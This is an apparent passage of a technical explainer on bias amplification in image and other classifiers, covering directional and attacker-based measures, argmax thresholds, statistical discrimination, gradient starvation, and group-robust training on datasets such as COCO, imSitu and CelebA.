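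| Correct about painting, but calls all painters women and everyone else men | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Labels half of each group as painting | 20 | 20 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The third and fourth classifiers each make ten errors, all in the stereotyped direction, but the 2017 measure gives one of them a score five times as high as the other. The directional measure gives both the same score.

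A simpler version subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the predictions. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses this to check whether automated scoring widens the difference in high scores between English learners and other students. For the gender-only rule above, the simpler version gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is twice the directional value because the simpler version adds the two groups' changes, while the directional measure averages them.

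### Keyboards and hidden people

Zhao and colleagues listed keyboards among the objects whose link with men grew. Men's share of COCO keyboard photographs was 70% in the training labels and 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky measured separately how a person's gender affected the model's object predictions and how objects affected its gender predictions. The model reported a keyboard in 0.20% of photographs of men, less than the 0.32% the data would suggest. But it labelled the person as a man in 78% of photographs that really had a keyboard, so it was using keyboards to guess gender.

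Even the original link between keyboards and men is doubtful. Men make up about 71% of the people in COCO, so their 70% share of keyboard photographs is roughly what we would expect by chance.

To test whether their measure separates the directions properly, Wang and Russakovsky trained networks to predict both objects and gender in COCO while they covered the people with noise or hid them completely. Hiding a person removes most of the gender cues, so gender should have less influence on the predicted objects, and the objects should have more influence on the predicted gender. The values are averages over five training runs:

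| | Person visible | Person covered with noise | Person fully hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 measure | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| Gender to object | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Object to gender | 0.027 | 0.043 | 0.049 |

The values for both directions changed as expected. The 2017 measure rose, which might suggest that hiding people makes the object predictions more stereotyped. The object-to-gender values for the two kinds of mask are too close to distinguish reliably, but the difference between a visible and a fully hidden person is clearer. For keyboards alone, the object-to-gender value rose from 0.02 to 0.31 when the person was hidden.

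If a model used gender as a shortcut to recognise objects, the effect would appear in the middle row. With the person visible, the value there is 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.002, so this experiment provides no evidence of such amplification on average. The average can conceal opposite changes for individual objects, such as 0.015 for hot dogs and −0.014 for couches. Values in this direction are also small by construction, because most objects are rare. A model that reported keyboards for men twice as often as it should would add only 0.003 to the score for that pairing. Wang and Russakovsky therefore warn against comparing the sizes of values in the two directions.

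### What a different threshold removed

The model behind the original COCO result labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky changed only the gender threshold, so that the share of predicted men matched the data. Mean amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 by the 2017 measure. The constraints had reduced it only to 0.021 and required far more computation.

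A rough calculation suggests why such a small adjustment had such a large effect. Most COCO objects (87%) appear with men more often than with women. If a model overstates men's share by 4.4 percentage points for every object, men's share rises by 0.044 for these objects and women's share falls by 0.044 for the rest. Averaging these changes across all objects gives about 0.032, most of the reported 0.040, even if the model hasn't exaggerated the link between any particular object and men. The same tendency could explain about half of the eight-point rise in men's share of the keyboard photographs.

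The result therefore undermines the COCO average as evidence that training strengthened the links between objects and gender, and weakens the case for using the constraints on that dataset. Anyone using the model with its original threshold would still have received too many people labelled as men, with more women mislabelled as men than men as women. An average of 0.001 could also result from exaggeration for some objects and the opposite for others, and it comes from the measure that gave the wrong sign for ovens.

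Matching the overall share also doesn't always remove amplification. The gender-only rule matches that share in the 80 photographs and still scores 0.25. The adjustment worked on COCO because the error there was mostly predicting too many men overall.

Wang and Russakovsky did not repeat the test on imSitu, the source of the cooking example, and other evidence suggests that a threshold would not explain all of the amplification there. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2020) measured amplification using the probabilities an imSitu model assigned to the possible answers, not just its top answer. A photograph with a 60% chance of showing a woman cooking and a 40% chance of showing a man cooking counted as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. Measured this way, mean amplification was 0.032, compared with 0.097 for the model's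 top answers. The setup was meant to follow that of Zhao and colleagues, but 0.097 is about twice what they reported for the same dataset, so the exact sizes deserve some caution.

Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities to match the training shares. This brought amplification in the probabilities close to zero (−0.005), but in the top answers it fell only to 0.067, about two thirds of its original level. This suggests that the exaggeration in the top answers comes mainly from the forced choice. The researchers suspect that overfitting caused the amplification of 0.032 in the original probabilities, because the probabilities became more extreme as the model began to fit its training examples too closely, but they did not test this separately.

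### Zero amplification, and chance

A model with zero amplification still reproduces whatever pattern its labels contain. If a hiring dataset records decisions that were unfair to women, a model that copies them exactly scores zero. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but among people who did not reoffend, the tool wrongly classed members of one racial group as high risk much more often than members of the other. The records behind such tools also reflect who the police arrested, which is not the same as who committed crimes.

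The measure makes most sense when the labels are correct, so that a perfect model would match them, as with objects in photographs. It has no natural baseline when a model fills in a blank in a sentence, because many answers are acceptable. Researchers must then choose a baseline, such as equal shares or labour statistics, and Wang and Russakovsky found that this choice could change the measure from positive to negative.

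Chance in training is a more practical problem. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a different random seed produces a slightly different model. Wang and Russakovsky trained three kinds of network five times each to judge from photographs of faces whether a person was young or had a big nose. The networks ranked in the same order for accuracy on every run, but their ranges for bias amplification overlapped so much that none was clearly the fairest. Training rewards accuracy but doesn't constrain bias, so runs that are about equally accurate can differ in bias. Of 48 fairness papers they checked, 25 gave at least one fairness result without a margin of error.

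Studies of other kinds of model have found the same. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several, including one that trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds and found enough variation to question the value of common remedies. For speech recognition, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated how many runs a reliable comparison needs. On one fairness measure, five runs per system would usually be enough to detect a difference of a given size when speakers were grouped by ethnicity, but it would take 94 when they were grouped by accent. These estimates come from only six runs and are rough, but they make it hard to rely on a change of one or two hundredths in a single model, which is about the size of the improvement from the constraints.

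### Several attributes at once, and balanced data

Photographs usually contain more than one thing that can go with a gender. In imSitu, most people who are unloading something are men, and so are most people indoors, but most people unloading something indoors are women, often with laundry or dishes. A model could exaggerate that combination while a measure that treats each label separately shows nothing. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang therefore apply the 2021 measure to every combination of labels *m*, and they ignore the sign of each change:

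$$\text{Multi}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal G||\mathcal M|}\sum_{g,m}\left|\Delta_{gm}\right|$$

They also report how much the changes vary between combinations. Ignoring the sign of each change keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. On a version of imSitu with equal numbers of women and men for each label, the average change in the direction from label to gender was 0.007 with signs included and 0.119 with signs ignored.

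The larger number is not necessarily the better measure, because it counts a weakened stereotype the same as a strengthened one, and chance variation can only raise it. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) adds that a combination with a handful of photographs counts as much as one with thousands, and proposes leaving out combinations with fewer than a minimum number of photographs.

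Balanced data cause a different difficulty. If women and men appear equally often with every label, there is no correlation for the 2021 measure to follow, and when the model guesses gender, the excess of one gender cancels the shortage of the other. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, had already proposed a measure that avoids this. They train a second model, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels of a photograph, and another to guess it from the first model's predictions. Bias amplification is the difference in how often the attackers succeed:

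$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

Here λ_M is the attackers' success rate at guessing gender from the model's predictions, and λ_D is their success rate from the true labels. The researchers first add random errors to the true labels until the labels are only as accurate as the model (*a* in the formula), so that ordinary mistakes do not distort the comparison. On a balanced version of COCO, the attackers guessed correctly 63% of the time from the predictions and 53% from the labels. The difference was also about ten points on the original, unbalanced data.

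That comparison is biased towards finding amplification, because the attacker received graded scores for the model's predictions but only yes-or-no values for the labels, and graded scores carry more information. If photographs of women produce slightly higher scores for "handbag", an attacker can use the difference even when no score is high enough for "handbag" to appear in the output. An attacker's success is therefore limited as evidence in the same way as a probe's success on a medical model.

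Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, combine the attackers with the two directions. For the influence of gender on the task, one attacker guesses the true task labels from gender and another guesses the model's task predictions from gender. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are their success rates, the measure is

$$\text{DPA}=\frac{\Psi_M-\Psi_D}{\Psi_M+\Psi_D}$$

The gender-only rule in the 80 photographs is 75% accurate, so a quarter of the true labels must first be flipped at random. Gender then predicts those labels 62.5% of the time and the model's labels 100% of the time. The measure is the difference between these rates divided by their sum, 0.375/1.625, or about 0.23. In a masking experiment on balanced COCO photographs, it rose from 0.02 to 0.10 as the researchers hid more of each person, while the 2021 measure stayed at zero. The network was relying somewhat more on the background to guess gender,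 including skis and other unlabeled objects that nobody had balanced.

The newer measure is not always preferable. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and an employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The hiring rate is 25% for both, so the 2021 measure treats the data as unbiased. The newer measure treats the data as biased because the four combinations of gender and outcome differ in size. Tokas and colleagues recommend the 2021 measure for such cases. Their measure also gives only a total for each direction, so it cannot show which activity is responsible.

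The measurement needs another adjustment for captions, because a sentence can suggest a person's gender through its verbs and descriptions as well as the objects it names. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) hide either the gender words or the object words and test how well an attacker can recover the hidden words, first from human captions and then from a model's. The remedy depends on the direction of the bias. They suggest training on more photographs of women with other objects if a captioning model adds knives when it sees women, and on more photographs of men with knives if it assumes that a person with a knife is a woman.

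## Why the most accurate guess can exaggerate a correlation

A classifier can exaggerate the link between a group and an answer even if it has learned the true odds for every case. The exaggeration can come entirely from the rule that turns those odds into answers, as it does with the 80 photographs.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022) give a simple example in *Data Feedback Loops*. Each photograph in a collection shows a female healthcare worker, and nothing in the picture indicates whether she is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the women are nurses. "Nurse" is the better guess for each photograph, so the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. The share of nurses rises from two thirds in the data to 100% in the predictions.

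The general argument has four premises:

1. Developers judge the model by how many answers it gets right.
2. The model has to give one answer per case, and earns nothing for a hedge.
3. For some people, the evidence about what they are doing is weak.
4. The person's group shifts the odds, and the model can tell which group the person belongs to.

When the evidence about a person is weak, the most likely answer is the one that is true of most people in their group. A model that makes as few errors as possible gives that answer every time, even for people who are exceptions. Its predictions then differ between groups by more than the true answers do.

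### How much exaggeration accuracy demands

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, calculated the size of the effect for an idealised classifier. They assume that each feature follows a bell curve within each class, with the same spread in both classes, and that the features are independent once the class is known. All the evidence in a photograph can then be combined into a single number x, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. It averages D/2 for people who are painting and −D/2 for people who are not. D is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so a small D means weak evidence.

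Let p be the share of people who are painting, and suppose it is at least one half. Given the evidence x, the odds that a person is painting are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{Dx}$$

The most accurate classifier answers "painting" whenever these odds are above 1, which happens when x is above the cut-off

$$\beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If p is more than one half, the cut-off is negative, so the classifier answers "painting" even when the evidence points slightly the other way. The weaker the evidence, the lower the cut-off. Proposition 1 in Leino and colleagues gives the resulting amplification B, the predicted share minus the true share:

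$$B=1-p-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The first Φ term is the proportion of non-painters whose evidence falls below the cut-off, and the second is the corresponding proportion of painters.

The proposition describes one population, so the 80 photographs need two calculations, one for the 40 women and one for the 40 men. Assume that the model always identifies gender correctly and that the evidence is equally strong for both. For women, p is 0.75. With D = 1, β is −1.10, and the predicted share, p + B, is

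$$1-0.25\,\Phi(-0.60)-0.75\,\Phi(-1.60)=1-0.069-0.041=0.89$$

The result for men is the reverse, because 75% of them are not painting. The table gives the results for three strengths of evidence. In the last column, the cut-offs have moved just far enough that the predicted shares equal the true ones.

| D | Women labelled as painting (true share 75%) | Men labelled as painting (true share 25%) | Gap in points (true gap 50) | Accuracy | Accuracy with true shares |
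|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 97.6 | 75.1% | 68.8% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 11.0% | 78.0 | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 21.4% | 57.2 | 87.3% | 87.0% |

With D = 0.5, the model almost always gives the same answers as the rule that uses gender alone, and it is barely more accurate than that rule, which gets 75%. With D = 1, a model that ignored gender and used only the other evidence would be right 69% of the time, and its predictions would differ between women and men by only 19 points, which is less than the true gap.

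The most accurate guess exaggerates a correlation only when the group is already unevenly split. If exactly half of a group is painting, β and B are both zero, however weak the evidence is.

Leino and colleagues compared the formula with four public datasets that roughly fit its assumptions. For a diabetes dataset, the formula gives an amplification of about 0.09, and the trained classifier showed 0.08. The match was looser for drug use (0.17 from the formula, 0.12 from the classifier) and forged banknotes (0.01 and 0.04). The drug-use classifier was right only 75.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 78% of the time. It was therefore not the most accurate classifier possible, so the formula describes it only loosely.

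### Probabilities and random draws

A model that reports probabilities doesn't have to exaggerate a correlation. Its scores are calibrated if they match how often things happen, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 for painting are painting. If the scores are calibrated within each group, their average for a group equals the group's true rate. This is why the gender-only scores for the 80 photographs matched the data before the threshold was applied.

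Scores that are calibrated across a whole dataset can still misstate the differences between groups within it. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) examines classifiers that detect the values a sentence expresses, with scores corrected on a collection that was about 90% news. The corrected averages were right for the whole collection but shrank the differences between kinds of text. If party manifestos express a value more often for reasons the classifier cannot detect in a single sentence, their average stays too low. Averaging scores can thus understate a difference that picking the most likely label for each sentence would overstate.

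A model can instead draw each answer at random according to the probabilities, labelling each woman as painting with 75% probability. This keeps the proportions right on average but lowers accuracy. Each guess is right with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, so the expected score on the 80 photographs falls from 60 to 50.

Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, measured this trade-off on 6.4 million voters in North Carolina. A commercial file gave each voter a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories, then a single label, which was almost always the most likely category. The labels were right 84.4% of the time, but they counted 28.2% fewer African American voters than self-reports did. Inaccurate probabilities accounted for 16.3 points of this shortfall, and choosing the most likely category accounted for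 the other 11.9. Across the country, the effect mostly favoured whichever group was largest. That was white voters in most states, but Asian voters in Hawaii and African American voters in Washington, DC.

Random draws removed the part of the error that came from choosing the likeliest label, but cut accuracy to 77.6%. The researchers reached 84.1% by choosing all the labels together, as accurately as possible, while making the totals match the summed probabilities. Matching reduced accuracy so little because most of the labels it changed were close calls. The last column of the table above shows the same pattern: matching the true shares lowers accuracy by 0.3 points when the evidence is strong, but by more than 6 points when it is weak.

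Dong and colleagues also proved that choosing the most likely label is the most accurate rule if the probabilities are right, but that it can still bias predictions even when the model's scores are calibrated. The rule can over-predict any label by at most the average probability that the model assigns to wrong answers.

### Does the model have to give one answer?

Some products force a model to give a single answer without a strong reason. Twitter used to crop pictures around the point that a model scored as most likely to attract the eye. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) joined pictures of white women to pictures of Black men, and the crop favoured the woman 63.5% of the time. Scores for different people in a picture often differed only slightly, but Twitter always used the highest, so everyone who posted the same picture got the same crop. The researchers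 call this argmax bias, though they did not measure how much of the disparity it caused. Choosing the crop by random draw would have cropped identical pictures differently. The researchers preferred to show the whole picture where possible and otherwise to give users more control.

Leaving uncertain cases unlabelled can make the exaggeration worse. When Dong and colleagues kept only labels with a probability of at least 80%, accuracy among the labelled voters rose to 92.8%, but the distance between the labels and the true racial mix more than doubled. The same happens in the painting example. With D = 1 and the same 80% rule, about half of the women get no label, and 99% of the rest are labelled "painting". Because the odds for women favour painting, the model needs stronger evidence to be confident that a woman is not painting.

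Neural networks do not always choose the most likely answer, even when developers intend them to. Taori and Hashimoto discuss evidence that networks which fit their training examples exactly can behave as if they were drawing answers at random. A model that copies the label of the most similar training photograph illustrates this. If the photographs are otherwise indistinguishable, such a model labels three women in four "painting". In one of their experiments, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the share of "dog" predictions stayed close to half. But the network was 94% accurate on a standard version of the task, so there were few uncertain cases in which it could exaggerate. On the imSitu photographs, where uncertainty is much greater, their model predicted a woman 90% of the time for activities in which women made up about 70% of the agents.

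### Is accuracy the right goal?

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the best threshold is no longer 0.5. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, Patty and Penn (2022) consider an employer who gains 1 from hiring a qualified person and loses 2 from hiring an unqualified one. This employer should hire only people whose chance of being qualified is at least two thirds.

The choice of threshold can matter more than what the model has learned. If the model for the 80 photographs is given only gender, a threshold of 0.8 labels nobody as painting and a threshold of 0.2 labels everybody as painting. With either threshold, the gap between women and men disappears. Neither threshold is useful if both kinds of error are equally bad, but either could be right if one kind were much worse.

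Accuracy on today's cases also doesn't measure the effect of reusing a model's answers as training data. Taori and Hashimoto simulated a developer who repeatedly retrains an imSitu model on a growing collection in which the model itself labelled 80% of the new photographs. Over 16 rounds, the predicted share of women in the activities described above rose from 90% to 97%.

### What economists call statistical discrimination

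Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define statistical discrimination as using visible characteristics, such as race or gender, as a proxy for relevant ones that the decision-maker cannot see. It requires no hostility towards the group. In a model by the economist Edmund Phelps, an employer sees a test score θ, which equals a worker's skill q plus random error. If skill has mean μ and variance σ² in the worker's group, and the error has variance σ²_ε, the best estimate of the worker's skill is

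$$E(q\mid\theta)=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\theta+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,\mu$$

The noisier the test, the more the estimate depends on the group average, just as a classifier depends more on gender when the brush is hard to see.

Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, point out that if employers pay each worker this estimate, groups with the same average ability receive the same average pay. Individuals may be overpaid or underpaid, but the errors cancel out, as they do for calibrated scores. Equal average ability no longer guarantees equal treatment when employers use a hiring cut-off. In their extreme example, Black and white workers are equally able, but the test is perfectly reliable for white workers and useless for Black workers. An employer who accepts only people with above-average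 expected ability hires half of the white workers and none of the Black workers.

Patty and Penn give a milder version. Half of the men and half of the women are qualified, but a man with a high test score has an 80% chance of being qualified, while a woman with a high score has a 60% chance. With the threshold of two thirds, the employer hires every high-scoring man and no women. The calculation for the 80 photographs assumed equally strong evidence for both groups. When the evidence is stronger for one group, a hard cut-off can create a large difference between groups that are equally qualified.

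The comparison has limits. Aigner and Cain assume that competition weeds out employers who misjudge a group, whereas a trained model can stay in use even if its odds are wrong. In another line of theory, begun by Kenneth Arrow, low expectations discourage members of a group from acquiring skills and so become true, but labelling a photograph cannot change what the person in it was doing. Patty and Penn note that hiring on the basis of gender is illegal, so an employer cannot defend it by showing that gender improves the predictions.

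### Which amplification costs accuracy to remove

With the same evidence, removing the amplification that the most accurate rule produces always adds errors. Leino and colleagues call this amplification "unavoidable", but better evidence reduces it. In the painting example, raising D from 1 to 2 cuts the excess for women from 14 percentage points to less than 4. Removing only part of the excess can also add few errors, because the first labels to change are those for which both answers are almost equally likely. With D = 1, halving the excess lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points, and removing all of it lowers accuracy by 2.3.

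Any amplification beyond this amount is avoidable. If the evidence has a strength of D = 2 and a classifier still labels 89% of the women as painting, it is making errors that a better cut-off would prevent. Leino and colleagues found that training can cause such errors by relying too heavily on weak features. Jia and colleagues reduced amplification in their imSitu model while accuracy fell only from 23.2% to 23.1%, which also suggests that some amplification is avoidable. The amplification that remained in the top answers may be necessary for that level of accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether a different rule could have removed more of it at the same error rate.

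## Why training favours the easier cue

Even a classifier that weighs all its evidence correctly exaggerates some correlations, because accuracy requires it. Trained networks can exaggerate them more, because they often fail to learn or use part of the evidence in their training data. A network that is good at recognising gender but bad at recognising brushes will guess from gender even when the brush is clearly visible.

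Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which at each step adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The features a network learns depend on this process as well as on how informative each feature is.

### Simple and common features come first

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) examined data in which several features, some simple and some complex, each predicted the label perfectly. When the researchers scrambled the complex features after training, the networks still classified perfectly (an AUC of 1.00), but scrambling the simplest feature left them no better than guessing, even though the complex features still determined the answer. The pattern held for several kinds of network, optimiser and regularisation. Researchers call this tendency to rely on simple features "simplicity bias".

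"Simple" is easy to define only in constructed data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define it rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. Gender is plausibly a simpler feature than cooking, which can look like many different things, but that remains an assumption.

How often a feature appears also affects how quickly a network learns it. In the simplified setting of *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), every example of a class has one feature and only some also have a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one is present. The paper named this effect gradient starvation.

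### Gradient starvation

The usual loss for a two-way classification explains why a learned feature can hold back others. Let m be the model's score in favour of the correct answer, negative if the model favours the wrong one. The loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The pull is also the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. At the start of training, m is about 0 and the pull is 0.5. If a gender cue alone raises m to 4, the pull falls to 0.018, about a twenty-eighth of its initial value. Even if the photograph contains a brush, it now adds very little to what the model learns about brushes.

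*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let s stand for a feature's strength in the training data, and z\* for how strongly the trained network responds to a feature. Feature i starves feature j if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0$$

The researchers prove that if two features overlap slightly across examples, strengthening the stronger one weakens the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, whose output is approximately linear in its weights.

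The researchers also trained an ordinary small network to separate two curved bands of points. When horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the bands, the network ignored vertical position, and its dividing line ran very close to some points. When they shifted the points slightly so that horizontal position was no longer enough, the network used both. Longer training and standard regularisation did not make the first network use vertical position.

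Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores so that examples keep contributing to training. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy rose from 24% to 68%, close to the 73% reached by a network trained on grey digits. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

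This experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the claim that the errors were avoidable. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted the training labels better, so even an ideal learner would have followed it whenever the two disagreed. The researchers also used the test data to tune every method.

Starvation can also help, because a network cannot overfit to features it never learns. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off in which relying on a spurious correlation can improve accuracy on new data of the same kind.

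### Too much weight on many weak features

Leino and colleagues found that a classifier trained by gradient descent can give weak features too much weight when training data are scarce. They generated artificial data with two equally common classes, each with one strong feature, then added up to about a thousand weak, noisy features that all favoured the same class. An ideal classifier would give each weak feature a small weight and predict the classes equally often. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent gave them larger weights, and the errors added up because they all favoured one class. In one test with 1,000 weak features, the model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often. The excess shrank with more training data.

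Gradient descent seems to be largely responsible for the excess. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, showed the same excess when the researchers trained it by gradient descent, but very little with a different training method.

Leino and colleagues found a similar excess in a deep network trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to predict whether annotators had labelled a face "attractive". The two answers were almost equally common, so the most accurate predictions should have shown almost no excess, yet the network gave one answer 7.7 percentage points too often. The researchers then set the weights of all but the most influential features in the final layer to zero. The excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%, so nearly all of the excess was avoidable.

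Leino and colleagues measured how often the network predicted an answer overall and did not break down the result by gender. The same fault could also make the network tie an answer more closely to gender, because hair length, clothing and make-up are all weak signs of gender.

Gradient starvation and weak-feature overuse are compatible because they occur under different conditions. Gradient starvation, in which a network uses too few features, occurs when one feature is strong enough to lower the loss almost alone. A network overuses weak features when there are many noisy ones and too few examples to estimate how weakly each predicts the label. Both effects can make a model rely on gender, which is often easy to recognise and is also associated with many weak cues in a photograph.

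### Blond men in CelebA

In a standard test, models identify blond people in CelebA. Of about 162,000 training photographs, only 1,387, or 0.85%, show blond men. A model that got every blond man wrong and everyone else right would still be more than 99% accurate. *Gradient Starvation* reports an average accuracy of 94.6% after ordinary training, but only 40.4% for blond men.

Blond men are exception cases, and their pull on the weights does not fade in the same way. If a network confidently classifies a blond man as dark-haired, with m at −4, the pull is 0.98. Enough of these errors might make the network rely more on hair colour, but a large network can instead memorise the particular photographs.

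Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths on CelebA photographs, weighted so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors. On new photographs, they had better average accuracy than the narrowest network but misclassified more than 60% of blond men.

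A simulation in the same paper, with 3,000 examples of which 300 are exceptions, helps to explain why. The group cue is almost free of noise. The feature that truly defines the label is noisy, and by a rough calculation, using it alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples. A network that relies on the group cue needs to memorise the 300 exceptions, compared with about 480 examples if it relies on the true feature.

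When many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent tends towards the smallest, and memorising an example requires extra weight. For a linear version of the problem, Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\|w_{\text{group cue}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{true feature}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand sides measure the total size of the weights. Here n_min is the number of exceptions, n is the number of examples, σ² is the size of the random variation that the model can use for memorising, and the γ's are constants. The first bound grows only with the number of exceptions, while the second grows with the whole dataset, so relying on the group cue requires a smaller total weight if exceptions are rare enough.

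Giving exceptions more weight does not help a network that already fits every example, but removing common examples does, because relying on the true feature then leaves fewer cases to memorise than relying on the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues cut every combination of gender and hair colour to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs. The two networks had about the same average error.

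When the researchers trained on the full data without extra weight for rare groups, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so memorisation is not the whole explanation.

### What group-robust training changes

Instead of minimising average loss, group-robust training aims to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. In Group DRO, the best-known method, the aim is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;R_g(\theta)$$

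Here θ is the network's weights and R_g is the average loss on group g. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) found that this fails on large networks with ordinary settings, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. With a stronger penalty on large weights, or with early stopping, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points.

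*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a simpler method, last-layer retraining. It keeps a trained network's features unchanged and retrains only the final layer on a small dataset in which all groups are the same size.

The table combines results from *Gradient Starvation* with a newer comparison in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The newer paper's own method, MARLA, finds feature directions typical of examples the model handles poorly and adjusts the final layer only along those directions. GIC had the highest worst-group score on CelebA in that comparison.

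| Year | Method | Use of group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ordinary training | None | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| 2020 | Spectral decoupling | None in training | 91.6% | 83.2% |
| 2020 | Group DRO | In training | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 2026 | Ordinary training | None | 95.0% | 57.6% |
| 2026 | Last-layer retraining without group labels | None | 93.6% | 73.7% |
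| 2026 | MARLA | None | 95.2% | 82.8% |
| 2026 | MARLA | For tuning | 95.2% | 85.0% |
| 2026 | GIC | For tuning | 91.9% | 89.4% |

The 2020 figure for ordinary training is now out of date. Both papers used the same type of network, so training details probably account for much of the difference. The best worst-group scores have hardly changed. The newer methods improve on Group DRO mainly by needing fewer group labels and, in MARLA's case, by losing no average accuracy.

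MARLA's result is also the best evidence here that many of the errors on blond men are avoidable, because worst-group accuracy rose by 25 points while average accuracy stayed about the same. If these errors were necessary for accuracy, correcting them should have caused at least as many errors elsewhere.

MARLA's result also limits what gradient starvation can explain. MARLA changes only the final layer and cannot recover information that the features lack, so the original network must already have encoded hair colour reasonably well, but its final layer used that information badly. The information may have been available because the network had trained on everyday photographs before it was trained on CelebA, and a network trained from scratch might not have had it.

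These methods still depend on group labels, including some that don't use them in training. Just Train Twice trains a network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. Its accuracy on the worst-performing CelebA group was 81.1% when developers used group labels to choose its settings, but 48.3% when they didn't, which is lower than ordinary training achieves. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that the data held back for tuning often contained too few exceptions to the shortcut for the researchers to choose settings reliably.

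Developers also have to know which groups matter. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that there is always a group whose omission from Group DRO either leaves ordinary training as good a solution as any, or allows a solution that treats the omitted group worse than ordinary training would. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

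### How long a small group takes to count

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse how a small group affects gradient descent over time. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part:

$$L(\theta)=L_1(\theta)+L_0(\theta)$$

They call a solution "stereotypical" if it is a stationary point of L₁, where the majority's pull on the weights is zero, and "representative" if it is a stationary point of the full loss. They assume that the minority's loss has a slope and curvature of at most τ, a small number, and that the majority's loss curves by at least δ near its stationary points. If τ is small enough relative to δ, and the curvature changes smoothly, each representative solution has exactly one stereotypical partner, at a distance of no more than

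$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}$$

The smaller the minority, the closer the two solutions. The paper also proves that a step that lowers the total loss lowers the majority's loss too, except within a distance of 2τ/δ of the stereotypical solutions. From a random start, training therefore mostly improves results for the majority until it is close to one of these solutions. Because the slope there is slight, the remaining distance can take a long time. If training passes through the stereotypical solution, the time it needs to reduce the remaining distance to a fraction ε is at least

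$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where Λ is the greatest curvature of the total loss. In the paper's simplest example, with a typical step size of 0.01, covering 99% of the distance takes about 460 steps.

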